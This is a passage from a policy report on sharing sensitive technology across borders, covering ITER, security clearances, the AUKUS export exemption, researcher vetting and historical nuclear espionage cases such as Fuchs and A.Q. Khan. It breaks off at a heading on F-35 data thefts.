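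The Congressional Research Service blames the difficulty of building such a machine, the division of components among many partners, poor management, cost overruns and the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites a decision to line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic and more easily eroded by the hot gas. That change added about $1 billion to the cost.

Other accounts from 2022 describe manufacturing faults. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* (2022) reports that engineers found cracks in the thermal shields' roughly 23 kilometres of cooling pipes, and defects that complicated the welding of the vacuum vessel. France's nuclear regulator had also halted part of the work until ITER resolved three problems. That year, a European Commission official told the European Parliament that one-of-a-kind components were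 taking too long to make and that several members had fallen short on their contributions (Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain but their duration isn't clear*).

None of these accounts mentions export licensing as a cause of delay, and the documents on how ITER handles export control don't record a licence that held up construction. On this evidence, export control has had at most a small effect on ITER's schedule.

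Licensing could still have caused small delays that went unnoticed. Nobody has published figures on how long ITER's suppliers waited for licences, and an auditor might blame a late drawing on the division of work among partners without asking why it was late. But dividing the work causes problems even when partners can share information freely, because seven members making parts for one machine have to agree on designs, meet the same standards and finish in the right order. Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at the agency that manages Europe's contribution, complained in 2022 that political crises affected how quickly the members could make decisions. Sharing every drawing would not have solved that problem, which comes from governing a project jointly.

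### Russian parts after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the arrangement under much greater strain. European countries cut most official scientific ties with Russia but exempted ITER from their sanctions. Transport remained a problem because the European Union had closed its ports to Russian ships.

The most important part affected was a ring-shaped magnet about ten metres wide, which sits at the top of the tokamak. It was supposed to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but ITER had trouble finding a ship, and the magnet did not sail until November. Euronews (2022) reported that, according to a Russian scientist at ITER, the tokamak would not work without it. Electrical equipment travelling by road arrived some weeks late.

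Biagioni had predicted in July that the sanctions would "most likely" delay the whole project, while an ITER spokesman reported "remarkably little effect" (Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022)). The spokesman was closer to the truth about the magnet. ITER did not plan to install it for several years, so a six-month wait for a ship did not slow construction. AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024) reports that Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, acknowledged administrative and shipping difficulties but said they had not affected the way the project was carried out.

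Russian involvement has continued since then. The ITER Organization (2025) reports that it had 68 Russians on its staff at the end of 2021 and 93 at the end of 2024. A 30-tonne Russian test chamber reached the site in November 2025. In June 2026 Barabaschi signed an agreement on joint research and scientific exchange with the Kurchatov Institute, the Russian laboratory that assembled the first tokamak.

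Assembly has recently gone faster than planned. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in November and expect to install the last two by the middle of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

The other members could not have expelled Russia even if they had wanted to, because the agreement has no procedure for removing a member. It only lets members other than the European Union withdraw, after ten years. The lack of an expulsion procedure protects a long project from political quarrels, but it also means members must be willing to keep sharing technology with a country that may become an enemy.

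### Why fusion is easier to share than most technology

The members can accept that risk partly because a fusion reactor has few immediate military uses. The US Energy Department's rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes generally exclude fusion reactors. Tritium is the main military concern because nuclear weapons also use it, and both control-list entries that Hollis and Maynard found relevant covered tritium technology.

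No ITER member had a secret lead to protect. Soviet scientists invented the tokamak, and the members had a detailed joint design before they signed the agreement. ITER is an experiment that will never supply electricity, so a company that shares its work doesn't immediately lose customers.

The way ITER's members share technology may change as fusion becomes more valuable. At least 45 companies are trying to develop commercial fusion, and investors had put more than $7.1 billion into them by 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory now helps private companies obtain information from the American part of ITER, but only if they are licensed to do business in the United States, according to its *Accessing ITER Information*. The lab won't release other owners' background intellectual property, and it requires a signed agreement for anything under export control.

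Some members of the European Parliament already want Europe to rely less on Russia in fusion. In *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, Andersen (2026) expects Russia's place in ITER to become a much bigger question if the research produces a working energy source.

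## How do governments clear each other's people and share classified information?

Most of what ITER's members exchange is unclassified. Partners in a military project must also share classified information, so besides export licences they need agreements between their governments, approval for the companies involved and clearances for individual engineers.

### From the agreement to the engineer

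Two governments normally begin with a general security agreement, which sets out how each will protect the other's classified information but doesn't oblige either to share any. It matches up their classification levels, so that a country receiving a Secret file knows how closely to guard it. Each government promises to show the information only to people it has cleared, to use it only for the purpose the sender agreed to, and to report any loss.

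In January 2024 Japan had nine such agreements, with Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Italy, South Korea, the United States and NATO. Those with the United States, India and South Korea covered only military information, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *最終とりまとめ案*, the draft final report of an expert panel on security clearances.

Countries' classification levels do not always match. Japan's 2013 secrecy law has a single level, which Japan's agreements treat as equivalent to both Top Secret and Secret, and the law has no equivalent of Confidential. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014.

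The partners' security officials write a programme security instruction to apply the general agreements to a particular aircraft or missile project. It typically gives the classification of each part of the design and explains how to mark and send files, arrange visits and respond to a suspected leak. Engineers then don't have to reconcile several countries' rules every time they send a drawing. But the instruction can't override any partner's secrecy or export law.

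Anyone who wants to read a classified file needs a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that information. More than 4 million Americans hold clearances, but a clearance alone doesn't entitle someone who works on submarines to read about spy satellites. The person's employer usually needs approval too, so officials inspect the company's premises and look into its shareholders and directors. The Japanese panel noted that American guidance also requires the chief executive and board chair to hold clearances.

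### Why a foreign clearance is not enough

Another government would struggle to repeat the checks behind a British clearance, because most of the holder's police, financial and employment records are in Britain. Allies that have agreed to recognize each other's clearances therefore accept the British one. They still decide for themselves which of their secrets to share with Britain, and a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see the rest.

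Some American files carry the marking NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". A British officer with the highest clearance can't read one, even while working in an American office, unless the agency that produced it agrees to release it. Other files list the countries whose cleared citizens may see them. In a joint project, a single NOFORN paragraph can keep a whole document from the foreign partners until someone removes that paragraph.

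A country that receives a secret from an ally normally needs the ally's consent before passing it to a third country. The third country may not have promised the ally that it will protect the secret, and the ally may also want to conceal how it got the information. A government that passes on secrets without consent can expect to receive less information in future.

Japan applies a similar rule among its own agencies. Under a 2024 law, an agency must get another agency's consent before sending that agency's classified economic information abroad, and the foreign government must protect the information to the same standard as Japan (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information*, 2024).

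These requirements accumulate when several countries work on one document. If a British engineer adds British secrets to an American file, a Japanese colleague needs both governments to agree before reading the result.

### One file and two engineers

Suppose an American company has a Secret design file for a ship's radar. A British engineer and a Japanese engineer, whose governments have joined the project, need the file to design equipment that connects to the radar.

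| Approval | British engineer | Japanese engineer |
|---|---|---|
| General security agreement with the United States | In place | In place for military information |
| American decision to release the design to the country | Needed | Needed |
| Programme security instruction | Must allow the employer to receive the file | Must allow the employer to receive the file |
| Clearance for the employer | From Britain | From Japan |
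| Clearance for the engineer | British, at Secret level | Japanese, usually under the 2013 law |
| Need to know | Project confirms it | Project confirms it |
| American export permission | No licence if the AUKUS exemption applies; otherwise a decision within 30 or 45 days | Normally a licence and a signed non-transfer certificate |

Several of these steps can happen at the same time. The engineers and their employers can apply for clearances before the file is ready, and they don't have to start again for the next file. For the F-35, the American disclosure committee aimed to decide within 10 to 30 days.

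The two engineers' waits differ most at the export stage. An exemption under AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, may let the British engineer's employer receive the file without a licence. If the exemption doesn't cover the radar, American officials should decide on a licence within 45 days, or within 30 if the export relates to an agreement between the governments. Neither time limit applies to exports to Japan.

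The Japanese engineer might not need a licence either if the governments had signed an armaments cooperation agreement covering the radar. A separate ITAR exemption applies to exports under such agreements with any country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

Even when a British and a Japanese engineer both have a file containing American technology, the British engineer can't email a revised version to Tokyo without permission. Sending American technology from Britain to Japan requires American authorisation, and sending any British secrets in the file requires British consent. Britain and Japan are developing the GCAP fighter with Italy, so their engineers have good reason to track whose information is in each document.

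### Why Japan created a second kind of clearance

Japan's 2013 secrecy law covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, but not economic secrets. At the end of 2022, about 130,000 people could handle information protected by the law, and 97 per cent of them were officials. In the United States, about 30 per cent of clearance holders worked outside government.

The panel heard from Japanese companies whose foreign partners had withheld information. One said a foreign company had asked for its help but would not share enough sensitive information. Another worked on a joint project unrelated to Japanese military equipment, in which nobody on the Japanese side had a clearance. It waited a long time for information that was controlled but not classified, and never got a contract. Others could not attend briefings on foreign space contracts or seminars on dual-use technology because only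 clearance holders were admitted.

These are the companies' own explanations, and a partner may have had other reasons for saying no. In the project that failed, a clearance would have helped mainly as evidence that the company could keep a secret. Japanese business still wanted the law. In March 2024, the business federations Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued in *重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律案の早期成立を求める* that clearances would help companies join international research, and urged the government to make sure that other countries would accept the new system.

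Japan's economic security clearance law took effect on 16 May 2025. It lets the government classify unpublished information about essential services and supply chains, including related new technology, if disclosure could harm national security. Officials may investigate a person only if that person consents. They look at any links to hostile activity, criminal and disciplinary records, past mishandling of information, drug use, mental illness, drinking and finances. Critics warned that these checks could invade privacy, according to Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*.

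Under the 2013 law, each Japanese agency did its own checks, and companies with several government contracts complained about repeated investigations. The newer law lets one agency rely on an investigation done for another within the past ten years, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information*. An official who moves to another agency still needs a new assessment there, but not necessarily a new investigation.

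Japan's clearance system for economic security information started slowly. By the end of 2025, the government had cleared 18 people, all officials, although agencies had requested 217 investigations, and it had approved no companies to receive the information, according to the Cabinet Office's *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026). The government could still do its own work because agencies could let named staff handle the information without a clearance until 14 May 2026. Outside experts asked the government to find out whether companies lacked interest, found the security requirements too burdensome, or were waiting for agencies that had little to share.

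In one early sign of foreign cooperation, Japan's foreign ministry classified information on quantum technology it had received from a foreign government. But a domestic law can't make other countries accept Japanese clearances. The panel had said that Japan would also need new arrangements with its allies, and in early 2024 Japan's agreement with the United States did not cover economic secrets with no military connection.

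### What the AUKUS exemption covers

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. Congress later required the President to exempt many commercial arms exports to Britain and Australia from licensing once he had certified that their export controls were good enough. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries qualified, and the exemption began on 1 September.

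An American company registered with the State Department can now send weapons, parts, drawings or technical help to an approved British or Australian company (an "authorised user") without a licence. The exemption also covers transfers between British and Australian users. It applies to classified items, without the non-transfer certificate that such exports normally require, according to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). The companies must still follow their own countries' rules for protecting secrets.

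A related exemption helps with employees who hold two nationalities, a frequent difficulty for British firms on the F-35. For example, a British citizen who also has a French passport can receive classified items from an authorised employer without a separate American licence if they hold a clearance at Secret level or above from any of the three governments.

An exempt transfer generally has to begin and end in the three countries. In December 2025 the State Department added an exemption for companies supporting the three countries' armed forces abroad, but it rejected a proposal to let Britain and Australia themselves approve transfers to NATO members and other close allies. So a British company that receives an American part under a licence exemption still needs US permission to send it to Japan.

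### What the list of excluded technologies leaves out

The State Department keeps a list of technologies that still need a licence or another exemption. It includes most missile technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, nuclear weapons technology, cluster munitions, and parts specially designed for the F-22 fighter. It also includes much of the classified equipment for electronic warfare and intelligence, and the know-how for making military jet engines.

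The know-how for designing and building crewed submarines is on the list too, even though submarines are the best-known part of AUKUS. One commenter told the State Department that this restriction would disrupt the partnership's work. Officials kept it, saying they needed to protect critical technology and could process licences quickly.

An early draft of the list of exclusions was more restrictive. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* reported fears that the proposed exclusions would hold back cooperation on new technology and precision-guided weapons. The State Department narrowed the list before the exemption took effect, removing a restriction on source code and another on classified manufacturing know-how for some electronics and sensors. People working on guided weapons have reason to worry about the remaining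 limits on missile technology.

Removing the source-code restriction doesn't guarantee that Britain will get the F-35's software. The exemption lets American companies send eligible technology without a licence, but it doesn't oblige them or the Pentagon to share it.

### How much have companies used it?

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by December 2025, according to the final rule published on govinfo. The State Department said companies in all three countries had used the exemption, but not how many transfers they had made or how much time they had saved.

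Officials also compared three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia with the list of excluded technologies. The list ruled out the exemption for about 18 per cent of the requests. That share is fairly small, but it counts all requests equally, regardless of importance, and could easily include the most important technology for a joint project. Some of the other 82 per cent may have failed a different condition, such as the requirement that the recipient be an authorised user.

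Companies may also have kept applying for licences out of caution. For most of the exemption's first year or so, the State Department sped up every licence application for the two countries, so exporters could get a fast answer without learning the new rules. It now reserves the fast process for exports that can't use an exemption.

In February 2026, senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging wider use of AUKUS licence exemptions. A joint factsheet told companies to use them "rather than defaulting to licence applications" (Australian Department of Defence, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS*, 2026). This advice suggests that companies were not using the exemptions whenever they could.

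Some companies told the State Department that enrolment was slow and burdensome and differed between countries, and British firms complained of unclear instructions. The three governments also have separate lists of excluded technologies, which don't fully match. The department has since simplified some of the terms and says Britain has issued more guidance.

The exemption also does not help with equipment that one government sells directly to another. An American official told Congress in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade with Australia was done this way. This limit matters less for companies designing something together, because they need to exchange drawings and advice before there is any finished equipment to sell.

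### What shortened the wait

Before AUKUS, the United States had tried several other ways of approving many transfers at once. Defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia, which came into force in 2012 and 2013, removed the need for licences for some exports within approved groups of users. But exporters had to mark items specially and follow additional rules on recipients and records. The British treaty also left out much of the F-35's technology.

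The AUKUS exemption still requires users to be approved in advance, but with less paperwork. It has no special marking rules, and the State Department dropped a proposed record-keeping clause because ordinary ITAR rules already covered record-keeping. This is probably an improvement, but without figures on how much either scheme is used, nobody can say how much time it saves.

Quick approval alone may not attract companies. Few American firms used the F-35's global project authorisation, partly because of its expensive record-keeping.

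Canada's experience shows why the United States wanted Britain and Australia to strengthen their export controls first. Canada has long had an exemption for many unclassified military items, but the United States cut it back in 1999 after finding that people had sent American military technology to and from Canada without authorisation. The United States widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada tightened its controls.

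For technology that still needs a licence, a legal deadline seems to have sped up decisions. The State Department took an average of 16.6 days to process requests for technology that the AUKUS list excluded from the exemption, while its review of F-35 applications two decades earlier could take more than 50 days. The deadline alone may not explain the difference, because the requests were not the same and the department was already giving Britain and Australia priority. The 16.6-day average also leaves out the time companies spent preparing their applications.

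## What do export rules and vetting cost laboratories that employ foreign researchers?

The AUKUS exemption helps companies in three countries send each other drawings. Laboratories that hire people from many countries face another problem, because American law can treat them as exporting technology even when they send nothing abroad.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this rule. A laboratory can therefore give a foreign engineer a finished program without making a deemed export, but may need a licence before letting her read its source code.

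A laboratory can release technology to a foreign national just by letting them look at a specification. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its own staff, also lists demonstrations, spoken briefings and site visits as ways to release technology. The export rule on such releases applies to tourists, students and diplomats as well as employees, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The laboratory needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country.

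The EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR counts every citizenship the person has ever held, and any permanent residency they hold now. If an engineer was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, showing her dual-use technology counts as an export to Canada. Showing her a military design counts as an export to both Canada and China, and American policy forbids military exports to China.

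The EAR's deemed-export rule does not apply to foreigners with American permanent residency (a "green card"), refugees or people granted asylum. If a laboratory employs two Chinese physicists and only one has a green card, it may need a licence to show the other a file that it can show the first without a licence.

### The exclusion for research that will be published

Universities could hardly function if any seminar might count as an illegal export. In September 1985 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, setting how far the government could restrict research it funded. According to the White House (1985), the directive responded to widespread concern that keeping technology from potential adversaries could also restrain open scientific exchange. Its policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

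The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The government would control fundamental research that raised security concerns mainly by classifying it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the policy but warned that it left a loophole for further controls.

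The EAR contain a similar exclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rules do not apply to technology or software that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. But the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that others give them for the research. A university team could freely discuss its new findings about chips with a foreign student and still need a licence to show him a manufacturer's confidential manual.

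A laboratory that plans to keep a project's results secret can't use the fundamental research exclusion, however basic the science. Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they give a sponsor the right to approve publication or accept limits on which nationalities may join the team. A laboratory that agrees, as a precaution, to keep out researchers from one country may therefore need licences for the foreigners who remain.

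### Who has to be vetted, and for how long

Export law governs what a laboratory may share with its staff. Some governments also vet researchers before they can start work, and these checks can apply to people whom export law would not restrict.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires foreign postgraduate students and researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain a certificate before applying for a visa or starting research. People from the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Japan are exempt. In 2025 ATAS approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The refusal rate was 4.5 per cent overall, 7.3 per cent for researchers and 4.0 per cent for students.

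Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to a *Guardian* report carried by EdCentral, a site that collects education news. Applications roughly doubled between 2017 and 2025, which explains little of the increase. The *Guardian* linked the rise in refusals to a tougher British stance on scientific ties with China.

The US Department of Energy vets foreigners at its national laboratories even when their work is unclassified. Its current order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), requires officials to search government records on many visitors and employees before they start, and recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. The order also covers green card holders. A Chinese or Russian researcher who wants to work in a restricted field usually also needs an under secretary's approval, and the laboratory must explain how the United States would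 benefit.

How long vetting takes depends on the researcher's nationality and subject. In December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told staff that vetting people from seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, would take 45 days instead of seven days and had to finish before they arrived. The 45-day period also applied to any foreigner working on a sensitive subject. Vetting for most other foreigners still took seven days.

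Congress has banned citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia), starting in April 2025. The ban exempts permanent residents, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6222*, and the energy secretary can waive it only by certifying to Congress that a visit serves national security.

Other European countries have mostly left these decisions to universities, but in April 2025 the Dutch government opened a public consultation on a bill to screen people before they work with sensitive knowledge.

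| | Britain's ATAS | US Department of Energy laboratories | Dutch bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is vetted | Students and researchers in sensitive subjects, unless from an exempt country | Most foreign staff and visitors, with stricter checks for some countries and subjects | People seeking access to sensitive knowledge |
| Expected wait | 30 working days | 7 or 45 days at Jefferson Lab | Not in force in 2025 |
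| Refusals in 2025 | 1,343, or 4.5% of decisions | No comparable annual count | None |

### Late starts and lost recruits

The British government says it processes 98 per cent of Academic Technology Approval Scheme applications within 30 working days. Between January and mid-November 2025 it received 33,945 applications, and 670 took longer, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025).

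Universities have described much longer waits. The Russell Group, an association of British research universities, surveyed 1,450 students and staff and found that student approvals took 53 working days on average, EdCentral reported. Just over half the students waited more than 30 days. People with long waits may have been more likely to answer, but the scheme was also slower a few years ago. In November 2022 the government was considering 3,382 applications, and the oldest had been waiting 324 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2022).

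Even a small share of late decisions can harm laboratories, because research jobs often depend on grants with fixed dates. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, told a January 2026 debate that the university does not make a formal offer until a student has approval under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) (Parallel Parliament, *Westminster Hall*, 2026). The student can't apply for a visa without the offer, so a late ATAS certificate delays both. Some applicants had waited up to six months, and about a tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates affected.

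Chamberlain also said the Russell Group had told her that researchers had gone to other countries and that large companies had withdrawn from university projects because they could not wait any longer. These accounts show that universities have lost researchers and partners because of vetting, but not how many. The universities were asking for faster decisions, so they had reason to pick their worst cases. The government has said it can't calculate the effect on course starts, partly because some applicants never request a visa.

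Vetting can also keep researchers who are already in the country from travelling abroad. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing his visa when his father died. Officials told him that if he left Britain he would have to restart his visa and ATAS applications, and he missed the funeral. The minister replied that ATAS had finished its check in about 14 days, well within its target. The problem came largely from the visa rules and from the lack of anyone to ask. When Chamberlain rang the Foreign Office, which runs ATAS, the person who answered did not know what it was.

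The evidence from American laboratories is mostly advice to staff about what to expect. In its notice on the new checks, Berkeley Lab warned that approvals could take up to 60 calendar days and suggested postponing some visits and events. A two-month wait matters more for a specialist invited to help with an urgent problem than for a new permanent employee, who may need that long to leave another job. The record check then remains valid for two years, so regular visitors don't have to repeat it for each visit.

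*Beyond "Fortress America"*, a 2009 report by a committee of the US National Academies, argued that controls designed for the Cold War were weakening both American science and American security, since much of the best research was now done abroad. It recommended that controls lapse unless officials could justify them again, and that foreign scientists be allowed to enter the country more easily. The committee was led by John Hennessy, the president of Stanford University, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. Scowcroft's involvement makes it hard to dismiss the report as universities defending their own interests, but it was a panel's judgement and did not measure how much research the rules had prevented.

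### The security case

Seema Malhotra, the minister who answered Chamberlain, defended vetting with the familiar argument that shared knowledge "cannot be recovered". Research meant for a civilian purpose can also help a weapons programme, and it may be impossible to tell from an application which use the student intends. She said complex cases took longer because they needed checks outside her department's control.

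American politicians worry most about China. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote in a letter (US Senate, 2026) that the Department of Energy's laboratories had employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year and given long-term research assignments to another 1,300. They argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen, wherever they live, to help the country's intelligence services on demand. If so, a clean background check offers limited reassurance, because an honest researcher could be pressured later. But excluding Chinese nationals for this reason would bar thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

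Witnesses at a congressional hearing heard that Chinese nationals had taken information from the laboratories and used it to build advanced military technology, MeriTalk reported. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, wanted Congress to extend the weapons-laboratory ban. A bill called the GATE Act would extend it across the national laboratories and end access that officials had already approved, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

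The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, argued that ATAS was too lenient. It compared public information about researchers in seven sensitive subjects with a list of Chinese universities linked to the military, and found hundreds who would have been barred from almost all postgraduate study in the United States. It did not accuse them of stealing anything, so the study shows that the two countries' rules differ, but not that secrets leaked under the British rules.

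There is little evidence that vetting has prevented a harmful transfer. Nobody learns what a refused applicant would have done on the project. Britain's 1,343 refusals in 2025 could include many people who would have helped a foreign weapons programme, or very few. The government does not publish refusals by nationality, which makes them even harder to assess. Security agencies may know of cases they can't discuss, but outsiders can't check this.

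### A laboratory with an international staff

These rules would affect AI research more than most fields because so many of its leading researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, examined the backgrounds of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Of those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and about a quarter elsewhere. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and some of these people will since have become American citizens or permanent residents.

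A joint AI project in the United States would probably want to keep its best training methods secret, so it could not rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Sharing any controlled part of those methods with a foreign colleague could require a licence, unless the colleague had a green card. The project might reduce the paperwork by obtaining one licence that covers all its members, like the one Los Alamos obtained for its research on ITER's exhaust system. The licence might not cover an Indian engineer on the British team if India was not a member.

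The Department of Energy already makes an exception that could serve as a model. Citizens of countries that formally belong to one of its international projects, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, can receive information the project produces without going through the access review, as long as the participants have agreed to share it. The exception does not cover information that a partner brought from elsewhere, or entry to the laboratory, so researchers could receive each other's results while still waiting for permission to work on site.

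Moving the project to a British university would change which staff had to wait. Americans, Japanese and most Europeans would not need ATAS certificates, but Indian and Chinese researchers in sensitive subjects would. American export law would still apply, because the EAR also restrict the release of American technology abroad to employees from third countries.

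## What have partners' staff leaked, and would excluding them have prevented it?

Vetting delays honest researchers as well as dishonest ones, so the argument for it depends on how much harm the dishonest ones have done. Defenders of restriction often start with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb after Britain had cleared him and sent him to Los Alamos.

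### How Britain cleared Fuchs

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls wanted him for atomic work at Birmingham, but officials hesitated over his clearance and told Peierls not to explain the job to Fuchs. Peierls replied that a theorist was no use unless he knew exactly what the project was trying to do, and that "there was no half-way house", as Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes him. The officials gave way. Fuchs started in May, months before his vetting was complete, according to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* on Coldspur, a historian's blog. A document in the Soviet archives dates his recruitment as a spy to that August.

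MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had known for years that Fuchs was said to be a communist, but the claim had come from a consul of Nazi Germany and MI5 gave it little weight. When Fuchs joined the British mission to the United States in late 1943, General Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists had passed vetting. One MI5 officer thought Fuchs would be safer in America because he would struggle to meet communists there, and in 1944 advised against telling the Americans about his politics.

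In New York, Fuchs met Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence, and gave him papers on enriching uranium. In June 1945 he gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions. He continued spying after returning to Britain to work at Harwell, the new atomic research centre. Another MI5 officer warned in 1946 that Fuchs's quiet political life did not reduce the danger, but Fuchs kept his job.

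Historians commonly estimate that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design he had described. The estimate is uncertain because the Soviet Union was also short of uranium, and his information could not speed up mining. Without his help, Soviet physicists might have worked out more of the design themselves while they waited for plutonium.

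Neither vetting nor surveillance caught Fuchs. American codebreakers found wartime Soviet cables containing a description that fitted him, but the two governments wanted to keep the cables secret. According to The National Archives, MI5's own investigation produced no evidence of spying, and his conviction rested entirely on his confession. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison.

Klaus Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the already troubled talks on merging the British and American atomic programmes. Bennett writes in *What's The Context?* that the case shook atomic cooperation but left the wider alliance solid. The US Atomic Energy Commission had been accepting British and Canadian clearances as equal to its own. That March, a memorandum to the US attorney general suggested that foreign services should at least hand over a report on each person they cleared. Britain soon introduced much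 more intrusive checks for atomic staff, partly to reassure Washington.

Alan Nunn May, the British physicist whose exposure helped make the McMahon Act stricter, had less to give because he worked at the joint laboratory in Montreal, which designed reactors rather than bombs. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence a report on atomic research, along with tiny samples of enriched uranium and uranium-233. British vetting had missed his communist past. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Ottawa that September with papers that implicated him, and a British court sentenced May to ten years.

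### What the Soviet Union got from Americans

Theodore Hall, a New Yorker, joined Los Alamos at 18, straight from Harvard. In October 1944 he used his leave to find a Soviet contact and offer what he knew, and he later passed on an account of the plutonium bomb. The decoded cables exposed Hall too, but the FBI could not use them in court, and he did not confess. Nobody charged him, and the public learned what he had done only in the mid-1990s.

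David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, drew rough sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium. Gold collected material from Greenglass and Fuchs on the same trip in June 1945. After Fuchs confessed, the FBI found Gold, and Gold led them to Greenglass. In 2019 historians identified another American spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer.

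If the United States had kept the British out of Los Alamos, Moscow would have lost Fuchs, its best source on the bomb. It would still have had Hall's account, but with less detail and no second physicist to confirm it. Soviet leaders valued that confirmation because they suspected that the Americans might be feeding them false designs. Excluding the British might therefore have denied the Soviets part of the one to two years they gained from spying, but probably not all of it. The laboratory would also have lost the British scientists who led groups there, and Fuchs's own useful work on the bomb.

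### Khan at URENCO

Abdul Qadeer Khan did more lasting damage than any of the wartime spies except perhaps Fuchs, and he was not a citizen of any partner country. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a Belgian doctorate, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner, in 1972.

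The Dutch authorities gave Khan only a limited clearance. They apparently expected him to do less sensitive work and settle in the country with his wife, whom they took to be Dutch. Within days of starting, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, which his clearance did not cover. In late 1974 FDO sent him there for 16 days to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. By then he had written to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help. Staff at Almelo let him walk around freely, and at least one saw him taking notes in a foreign script.

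Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, who photographed centrifuge parts, saw secret drawings at Khan's home. He warned his superiors, but they did not want to hear it. In October 1975, after Khan had asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, FDO moved him to other work. Khan left for Pakistan in December with copied designs and lists of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, then a minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch had let Khan go because the CIA wanted to watch him. If that is right, the failure to stop him was partly deliberate. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

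Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Britain and Germany could have protected their designs by leaving the Dutch out, but they would have lost a founding partner and the Almelo plant. Enforcing the limits on Khan's clearance, which should have kept him out of Almelo, would have meant giving up much less. Checking only the citizens of the three member states would have missed him, because he wasn't a citizen of any of them.

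### Thefts of F-35 data

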